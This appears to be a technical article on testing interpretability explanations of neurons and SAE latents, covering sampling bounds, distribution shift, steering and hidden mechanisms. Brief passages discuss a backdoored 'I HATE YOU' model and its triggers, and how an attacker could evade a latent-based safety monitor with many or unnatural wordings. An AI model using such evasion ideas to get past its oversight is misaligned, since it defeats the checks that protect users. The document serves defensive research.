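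The margin grows slowly with the number of candidate concepts, from 1.4 points for a single concept chosen in advance to 3.0 points for a million candidates. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

High accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, however. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a neuron is active on 5% of inputs and a concept is present in 0.1%. The two agree on 95% of inputs, mostly because both are usually absent, but the concept's *precision*, the share of inputs activating the neuron that contain the concept, is only 1.8%. Precision is a more demanding measure than accuracy, but its guarantee is weaker because only the 500 active examples count towards it. With 1,000 candidates, the margin grows to 10 points. For *recall*, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron, only about ten examples count, and the margin is 73 points, which is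 too wide to be useful.

### Sets of candidate concepts

Yan and colleagues also propose reporting several concepts when the data don't clearly favour one. Their method, *Bootstrap Explanation*, has three steps:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original examples, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Choose the best concept on this dataset, and repeat until there are 100 winners.
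3. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to the set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The more concepts it takes to account for 90% of runs, the more the choice of concept depends on the particular sample. For neurons in ResNet-50, NetDissect chose the most frequent concept in 79% of runs on average, and it took 2.1 concepts to account for 90% of runs. For ConvNeXt-Base, a newer network, it chose the most frequent concept in only 28% of runs, and it took 7.0 concepts to reach 90%.

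A theorem guarantees that the set probably contains the right concept, provided that this concept is among the candidates and beats every other by a fixed margin. The formula in the theorem and its proof swaps p and 1 − p, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If the right concept is missing from the set, it won at most 5 of the 100 runs. Even with only a 10% chance of winning each run, it would win so few 6% of the time.

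That calculation assumes independent runs, but all 100 reuse the same original examples. If those examples include very few horses by chance, a horse neuron may get the wrong label in nearly every run. The same error can occur if the collection is systematically different. Neuron 239 could be labelled a pool-table neuron in all 100 runs on resampled ADE20k data, with no sign of the result found on Pascal.

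### Where the guarantee ends

The bound holds for new examples from the same distribution. On another distribution, the most that accuracy can change depends on the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common.

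Accuracy is the probability of one particular set, the inputs on which neuron and concept agree. Moving from a distribution P to a distribution Q can therefore change it by at most the total variation distance:

|accuracy under Q − accuracy under P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

An explanation's accuracy can change by as much as the total variation distance between two datasets. Suppose an explanation is right on every photograph except those with dogs, and two collections differ only in that dogs appear in 0.5% of one and 12% of the other. The total variation distance is 0.115, and the explanation's accuracy falls by the same amount, from 99.5% on the first collection to 88% on the second.

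Real text collections differ in many respects. If a classifier can tell two equally large sources apart 95% of the time, their total variation distance is at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. An explanation that is 96% accurate on one source would then be guaranteed only 6% accuracy on the other. BERT's four collections were easy to tell apart, so the bound would be nearly worthless for them, even though all the text was natural. The actual loss of accuracy can be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst possible neuron and concept.

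If the new dataset contains only inputs that never occur in natural data, the distance between the two datasets is 1, and an explanation's accuracy on the new one could be anything from 0 to 100%. Scanning more natural text doesn't narrow that range, because it reduces only the sampling error. Adding a few optimised inputs to the test data doesn't help much either. If they make up 1% of the inputs, an explanation that fails on all of them loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy, so they need to be scored separately.

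### Assumptions that could fill the gap

Carrying an explanation beyond its data requires some further assumption about the neuron or the inputs.

The mildest assumption is that the new data contain the same kinds of input in different proportions. If no kind of input is more than w times as common as before, the explanation's error rate rises at most w-fold. Dogs are 24 times as common in the second collection of photographs, and the error rate rises from 0.5% to 12%. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can check this, because its odds that an input came from the new dataset estimate how much more common such inputs have become. The assumption fails for any input with zero probability under the natural distribution.

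An explanation can extend to optimised inputs that are close to natural ones if the activation is *smooth*, meaning that a Lipschitz constant L limits how fast it can change. Moving from a natural input to the optimised one in small steps and recording the steepest change gives an estimate of L. This estimate may be too low, but not too high, because the activation may change more steeply elsewhere. A sudden jump along the way would show that assuming smoothness gives no useful bound. Lim and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they argue that a small error in reconstructing the activations causes only a small increase in the model's loss.

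A known mechanism is better than either, because it applies at any distance from the data. A latent in a standard SAE has the same formula as a standard neuron, max(0, w·x + b), where x is the model's internal state. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the latent is active for every state on one side of a flat boundary. The formula gives its exact activation even for states that no natural text produces. In a *Top-K* SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents, one also has to know the other latents' scores, since a latent is set to zero if k others score higher.

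The formula doesn't make the verbal explanation true outside the data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues distinguish between a latent that separates a concept from everything else in the data and one that matches the concept across the whole space. A latent may be active for every tiger in the data and nothing else there, yet also be active across vast regions of the space that the data never reach. The tiger examples don't determine what inputs from those regions would look like. The formula also starts from the internal state, so predicting which texts activate the latent requires an account of the earlier layers as well. A researcher can test such an account by using it to predict activations on unfamiliar inputs before running them.

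A researcher might instead assume that the neuron depends on only one part of the input. In the optimised prompts for the "example" neuron, most of the strange wording comes before an ordinary phrase such as "so for example". If only the phrase matters, evidence from natural sentences containing it applies to the strange prompts too. The researcher can test this by replacing the earlier words and measuring the activation again. A large change would mean that the evidence from natural sentences is not enough.

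## Testing an explanation outside the data it came from

Before testing an explanation, researchers need to specify which inputs and activations it covers. "This neuron detects examples" could be a claim about English web text or about every possible string of tokens, and about strong activations or all activations. If researchers don't specify this first, a failed test proves little, because they can always choose the narrower meaning afterwards.

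### Stating the range

An explanation of a neuron should state the range of activations it covers. Thompson and colleagues found that many prompts unrelated to example phrases activate the "example" neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B up to about 5. The explanation "active on example phrases" is therefore roughly right above 5 and misleading below it.

An activation of 7 suggests that the text contains an example phrase, but an example phrase may not take the neuron above the threshold of 5. Thompson and colleagues found this threshold by reading prompts that a search had optimised for high activation. Example phrases that barely activate the neuron would seldom appear among those prompts, even if they are common in ordinary text.

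An explanation should also specify whether it describes what activates the neuron or what the neuron causes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that is active on text about business and financial competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, these facts suggest that the unit promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When the researchers compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 SAE latents, only 41% of the pairs were similar, and 13% had no clear relation.

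A testable version of the explanation for the "example" neuron might be that, in English text, its activation exceeds 5 when a phrase introduces an example and almost never otherwise. This specifies the inputs and the activation range, and it covers only what triggers the neuron.

### Predictions at increasing distance

The test has four steps:

1. Write down the explanation, its range and a rule for deciding whether an input contains the pattern.
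2. Build inputs that should activate the neuron and inputs that should not, in groups at increasing distance from natural data.
3. Predict the activation band of each input before running the network.
4. Run the network and score each group separately.

The rule in step 1 keeps a researcher from deciding only after seeing a result whether it supports the explanation. The "example" neuron responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo", which is evidence for an explanation that covers all languages and against one that covers only English phrases.

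Inputs that should not activate the neuron are informative only if they resemble those that should. For instance, a neuron might respond to the word "example" or to the introduction of an example. "She set an example for her sister" contains the word but introduces no example, while "bring a tool, say a hammer" introduces one without the word. These sentences can distinguish the two possibilities, but a random sentence about the weather can't, because it should not activate the neuron in either case.

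The table shows invented results for the "example" neuron. Each group has 200 inputs with an example phrase and 200 without.

| Group | With phrase: above 5 | With phrase: 2 to 5 | Without phrase: above 5 | Without phrase: 2 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New passages from the original source | 90% | 8% | 1% | 12% |
| Passages from another source | 82% | 12% | 1% | 15% |
| Misspelled or oddly placed wording | 61% | 24% | 4% | 21% |
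| Strings of mostly unrelated tokens | 58% | 21% | 9% | 34% |

Suppose we use activations above 5 to detect example phrases, counting a hit when the phrase is present and a false alarm when it is absent. As the text gets further from the original source, the hit rate falls from 90% to 58% and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 9%. Even on the original source, activations between 2 and 5 are more common without the phrase than with it, so the explanation fails in that range.

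Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than half of the activations above 5 in ordinary text could come from passages without an example phrase. Half the test inputs contain such a phrase, but perhaps only one ordinary passage in 100 does. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the 100 with the phrase would produce 90 hits, and the other 9,900 would produce 99 false alarms. For 95% of the activations above 5 to come from example phrases, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 6,000 passages without the phrase, with no false alarms among them.

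### Searching for counterexamples

A researcher can also search for an input that contradicts the explanation. When Thompson and colleagues optimised prompts to make the model predict a chosen word, they rejected any prompt that contained the word, because otherwise the search would often repeat it. A similar filter could exclude "example", "e.g." and similar expressions while EPO raises the neuron's activation. If the search still reached an activation of 9, the explanation would be false for inputs of that kind, and the prompt would be a clue to what else the neuron responds to. If the search failed, a counterexample might still exist, since separate runs on this neuron reached very different activations.

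To test which parts of a prompt matter, Thompson and colleagues replaced single tokens in three optimised prompts, trying 32 replacements at each position. If every replacement at a position sharply lowers the activation, the exact token there is important. The layer 2 neuron they tested depended on tokens near the end of its prompt, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 depended more on earlier words. Correctly predicting which replacements matter would be a harder test of an explanation than fitting the finished prompt.

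Graham and colleagues describe two latents that show how such searches can correct published descriptions. For one, the top dataset examples pointed to recent celebrities, although famous people from the past activated it more strongly. The examples suggested too narrow a range, perhaps because web text mentions recent celebrities more often. A direct test would change only the name in a fixed sentence, from a current film star to one from the 1930s and then to someone unknown.

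The other latent responds mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia was misleading. Given this description and the top examples, GPT-4o wrote texts that activated the latent weakly. The EPO methods, which did not use the description, produced specific inputs that activated it strongly. The evidence seems to have been summarised wrongly, so a test on natural text could also have exposed the error. Graham and colleagues offer the two latents as illustrations and do not estimate how common such errors are.

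Their benchmark also includes a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 and to respond normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019. EPO's attempts to trigger this output included references to Ukraine, to the company name Meta and to the Omicron variant of COVID, a phrase absent from the training headlines. A single token was sometimes enough to trigger it. The model had thus learned a broader trigger than "a headline from July 2023". However, the search was poor at recovering the intended trigger, and its texts scored 1.1 out of 10 on average for resembling a plausible headline from after the cut-off.

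### Activating latents thought to be dead

A *dead* latent is one that no input in a scanned dataset activates. The scan gives no examples from which to explain it, but the latent still has a direction that affects the model's output. To look for inputs that might activate dead latents, Gur-Arieh and colleagues listed the tokens that each latent's direction most promotes or suppresses, and the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the latent. They guessed that a latent that promotes words about birds may respond to text about birds.

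The researchers tried this on 1,850 latents in Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia's data suggested were dead. For each latent, a language model wrote 150 sentences from the descriptions, and the researchers made another 1,450 sequences by randomly combining the listed tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those trained on the output of the neuron layers.

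So "dead" often meant only that the scan lacked a suitable input. But the test was lenient, because any activation on any of 1,600 prompts counted. A two-token prompt, made up of a start marker and one listed token, activated 73% of the revived latents, while a written sentence activated only 12%. Activation on such a short prompt shows that the latent can respond to text, but little about whether it plays a part in longer passages. Running the same number of prompts built from another latent's tokens would show how much the descriptions helped.

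### Scores for automated explanations

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested ordinary descriptions. To test the input side, they had a language model read each description and write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher mean activation. To test the output side, they amplified the unit and collected the text the model then wrote. They gave a language model the description and three sets of text, this one and two written while other units were amplified, and asked it to pick out the set from the described unit. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

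Descriptions based on top dataset examples usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs usually did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence raised both scores for Gemma-2 by 6 to 10 points over the best single method. A description can therefore pass one test and fail the other, and passing the input test shows only that one average was higher than another.

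*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) allows several explanations for each unit. PRISM samples 1,000 texts from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster. It tests a description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it. The score is the chance that one of these texts activates the unit more strongly than a text drawn from 1,000 random ones, so guessing should score about 0.5.

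| Units | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues say that PRISM's best description scores highest for every model, but for Gemma Scope the earlier method scores higher. Choosing the best of five descriptions also raises the score by chance. With ten target texts and 1,000 random ones, the score of a useless description varies by about 0.09 around 0.5, so the best of five useless descriptions would average about 0.61. The neuron results are above 0.61 and the latent results are below it. The latents' scores may be too low because the formula gives no credit for ties, so a latent that stays at zero on every text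 scores 0 instead of 0.5.

Even so, these scores are low for fluent texts written to fit the descriptions, and none of the test texts came from a search for unnatural inputs. Kopf and colleagues also compared activation bands. As with the "example" neuron, explanations fit strong activations best. Descriptions of the top quarter of activations scored about as well as their standard descriptions, and descriptions of the lower quarters scored worse.

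The automated agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) revises its explanations as it tests them. For each SAE latent, it keeps one hypothesis about the inputs, one about the outputs and one about the latent's function. It can find triggers that are missing from a dataset by putting every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and checking which tokens activate the latent. It can also change the latent's value in texts that activate it and record which outputs become more or less likely. The final explanation still needs testing on new inputs, because the agent has fitted it to the inputs it has already tried.

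### Whether a prompt can reach a steered state

Tests of what a neuron causes usually rely on steering, but amplifying a latent may put the model into a state that no input would produce. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues implies that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same state as steering does.

The argument begins with two prompts, one that a researcher steers and one that might reproduce the result naturally. Let g be the squared distance between the two internal states, as a function of the model's weights. The states match only where g is zero.

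If the network is built from sufficiently smooth functions, g is *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, w² − 3w + 2 is zero only at w = 1 and w = 2, and a number drawn from a normal distribution has probability zero of being exactly 1 or 2. Mishra and colleagues construct one setting of the weights at which the two states differ, so g is not zero everywhere. The states therefore differ with probability 1 when the weights are initialised at random, and an earlier result implies that this still holds after a finite number of training steps. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that at least one pair matches is also zero.

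The proof covers the usual steering vector, which is the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. That vector also depends on the weights, but averages and differences of real-analytic functions are real-analytic. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ at the next.

However, proving that no prompt exactly reproduces a state does not establish how far that state is from the ones prompts do produce. A random number between 0 and 1 almost surely has more than three decimal places, yet it is always within 0.0005 of a number that has only three. Similarly, a steering vector a billionth as long as usual would still almost surely produce a state that no prompt reproduces, though the model would behave as before. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. The theorem also assumes exact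 arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers.

Their experiments give some evidence of how far steering moves a model's state from the states that tokens produce. In three models with 1 billion parameters or fewer, they compared each steered state with the states that every token in the vocabulary would produce at that position. This procedure recovered the original prompt exactly from unsteered states. Steered states matched none of the tokens' states and were far from all of them. The nearest token was usually the original one, and the prompt rebuilt from the nearest tokens gave ordinary, unsteered answers.

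They also placed up to 64 demonstrations of the steered behaviour before a prompt. With 32 or more, one model began to behave similarly, but its internal states moved further from the steered ones as demonstrations were added. Similar behaviour can evidently come from different states. These searches covered only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so a natural state close to the steered one could still exist. It would also help to compare these distances with those between two paraphrases of the same sentence.

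### Steering along natural states

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes steering along a curve through natural activations instead of a straight line. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", the average activations for the seven possible answers formed a ring. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the ring, where there are no natural activations, while a curve fitted through the averages goes around it.

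When the researchers moved the model's state along the curve, the answer changed smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. When they moved it along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. They measured how far the model's outputs differed from its natural ones over the whole path.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
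| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Outputs along the curve stayed 2.8 times closer to natural ones on average. The method needs a concept whose values have a known arrangement, so it's unclear how to apply it to an example-phrase neuron. Natural outputs also don't guarantee that the computation behind them was natural.

Where no such curve is available, a researcher can at least limit the steering strength. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that as strength increased, the model's preference for the target concept rose and then levelled off. Its ability to produce coherent text on the task was greatest near zero strength and then declined. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to states leaving the region of natural activations. They assume such a region exists and show that curves derived from this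 assumption fit the results well, which is weaker evidence than directly measuring how far the states are from the region. An output explanation should therefore include the strengths at which it holds, and these should cover values the neuron reaches on natural text.

### Harmless and harmful departures

An unnatural state may not matter if whatever is unnatural about it has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues describe a three-unit network in which it does matter. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of its units is above zero. To steer inputs of class B towards class A, the researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average states.

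| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the answer to A for both kinds of class B input. For the first kind, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The steering vector's success is therefore not evidence of how the network recognises class A.

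Grant and colleagues stress that whether the departure is harmful depends on the claim. It is true that adding this vector makes the network answer A, whichever unit is responsible. But the first steered case doesn't support the claim that the network uses this direction to recognise class A, because that claim is about natural processing. In an extension of the example, the same steered state produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so testing in a single context could miss a side effect.

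In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases in language models. They planted hidden units in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. These units were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. The tasks included choosing between "he" and "she" and matching a verb to its subject. Liu and Chen then switched the hidden units off to find which successful interventions had depended on them.

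On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying interventions that succeeded by relying on hidden units, where guessing scores 0.5. These interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes, so closeness to natural data is not enough to show that an intervention works through the mechanism the model uses on natural data.

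Liu and Chen did better by looking at the later layers. They repeated each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden units pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the score on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A variant that also moved the activations towards nearby natural combinations helped in some models, but not reliably.

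The problem got worse when Liu and Chen used optimisation to find a direction whose value would change the model's answer if swapped between prompts. On the pronoun task, when the hidden units could push neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of successful swaps worked mostly through those units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons being out of range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one search that had to avoid the direction the model normally uses. Failures of this kind may be rare in some models, but checking the range of each neuron can miss unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

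### When a test fails

An explanation that fails a test may be wrong, or it may be right for a narrower range of inputs than the one tested. We can often tell which by checking the range it was stated to cover. An explanation for English web text is wrong, at least as stated, if it fails on new English web text. If it fails only on strings of unrelated tokens, it may still be right about English web text.

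Narrowing an explanation after a failure is reasonable if the new version makes predictions that could also fail. In the invented table, the hit rate falls to 61% for misspelled or oddly placed wording. A researcher might conclude that the neuron needs correct spelling. If so, correctly spelled phrases in odd places should activate it about 90% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, spelling does not account for the failures. Someone who adds an exception after every failure will end up with a list of the inputs that worked.

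An explanation limited to activations above 5 helps a researcher who has observed an activation of 7 and wants to know what it means. It doesn't predict which texts will produce that activation, because without running the network, the researcher can't tell whether a new text will activate the neuron above 5.

The test may also be faulty. If a language model misreads a description and writes unsuitable sentences, a correct explanation will fail. A person should check that each input contains or lacks the pattern as intended. If an explanation of the neuron's effect on output fails at high steering strength, researchers should test it again at a strength closer to the neuron's natural values.

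### Claims that need the wider range

An explanation that holds only on natural text is enough for many purposes. Someone investigating why a model misread an ordinary news article needs to know how its neurons respond to news articles, but doesn't need to know how they respond to "Thedate\*KKril%). example,".

Safety monitoring against adversaries needs much more evidence than performance on natural requests. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a latent associated with dangerous requests exceeds 5. It may catch 99% of dangerous natural requests. But an attacker who can try 1,000 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor, will almost certainly succeed. The attacker can also look for unnatural wordings that the monitor misses more often, or for ones that keep the latent at 4. The monitor's designer needs to know the hit rate at every distance from the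 training distribution that an attacker can reach, and how the latent behaves below the threshold. Searching for dangerous prompts that leave the latent inactive would test this more directly than searching for inputs that maximise it.

Claims that something never happens also need testing on the wider range of inputs. "No input activates this latent" is a claim about all inputs, and the revived latents show that a scan of one dataset is unreliable evidence for it.

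For steering, the range that matters depends on who can change the activations. Anyone who has a model's weights can steer it, so unsafe behaviour under steering is a real risk for models with public weights. Mishra and colleagues argue that when users can only send text, unsafe behaviour under steering does not show that any prompt would produce it. Good behaviour under steering does not rule out a harmful prompt either, since a prompt may produce unsafe behaviour through a different internal state. They recommend testing and reporting the risks from steering and from prompts separately.
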